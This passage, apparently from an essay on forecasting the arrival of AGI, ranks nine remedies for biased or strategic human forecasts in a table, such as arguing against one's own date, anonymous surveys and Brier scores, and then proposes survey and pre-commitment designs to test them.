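| Rank | Remedy | Problem it treats | Evidence | Fit to AGI dates |
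|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arguing against one's own date | Sincere bias | Good, from experiments on law and policy | Good, since it needs no result |
| 2 | Anonymous surveys of people with opposed interests | Strategic reporting, selection and biases that cancel | Moderate | Good, but shared bias remains |
| 3 | Independent forecasting bodies | Pressure from employers | No trials | Good, if they can get company data |
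| 4 | Training and teams | Sincere errors | Strong for events within two years | Partial |
| 5 | Brier scores and bets | Strategic reporting | Strong for near-term events | Poor, except on milestones |
| 6 | Panel-scored questions | Strategic reporting | One large trial, on events within a month | Partial, and easy to misread |
| 7 | Judging arguments without names | Readers' bias | Little on forecasts | Good for arguments, useless for bare dates |
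| 8 | Adversarial collaboration | Misunderstanding | Little change of mind on AI | Useful mainly for locating disagreements |
| 9 | Public disclosure of stakes | Hidden conflicts | Made advice worse in one experiment | Poor without a known discount |

The first two methods also take little effort, and a survey could combine them by asking each respondent for a date, then for the best reasons it might be wrong, and then for a final date. Skipping the middle step for a random half of respondents would show whether that step changes the final dates, and whether it changes them more for people with shares in AI companies.

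The mock lawsuits suggest another precaution, which nobody has tested on AI forecasters. Litigants who estimated the award before learning which side they were on had no side to favour. Similarly, people about to join an AI company, apply for a safety grant or start a book on the subject could first write down when they expect transformative AI and why, then compare that with what they believe a year later.
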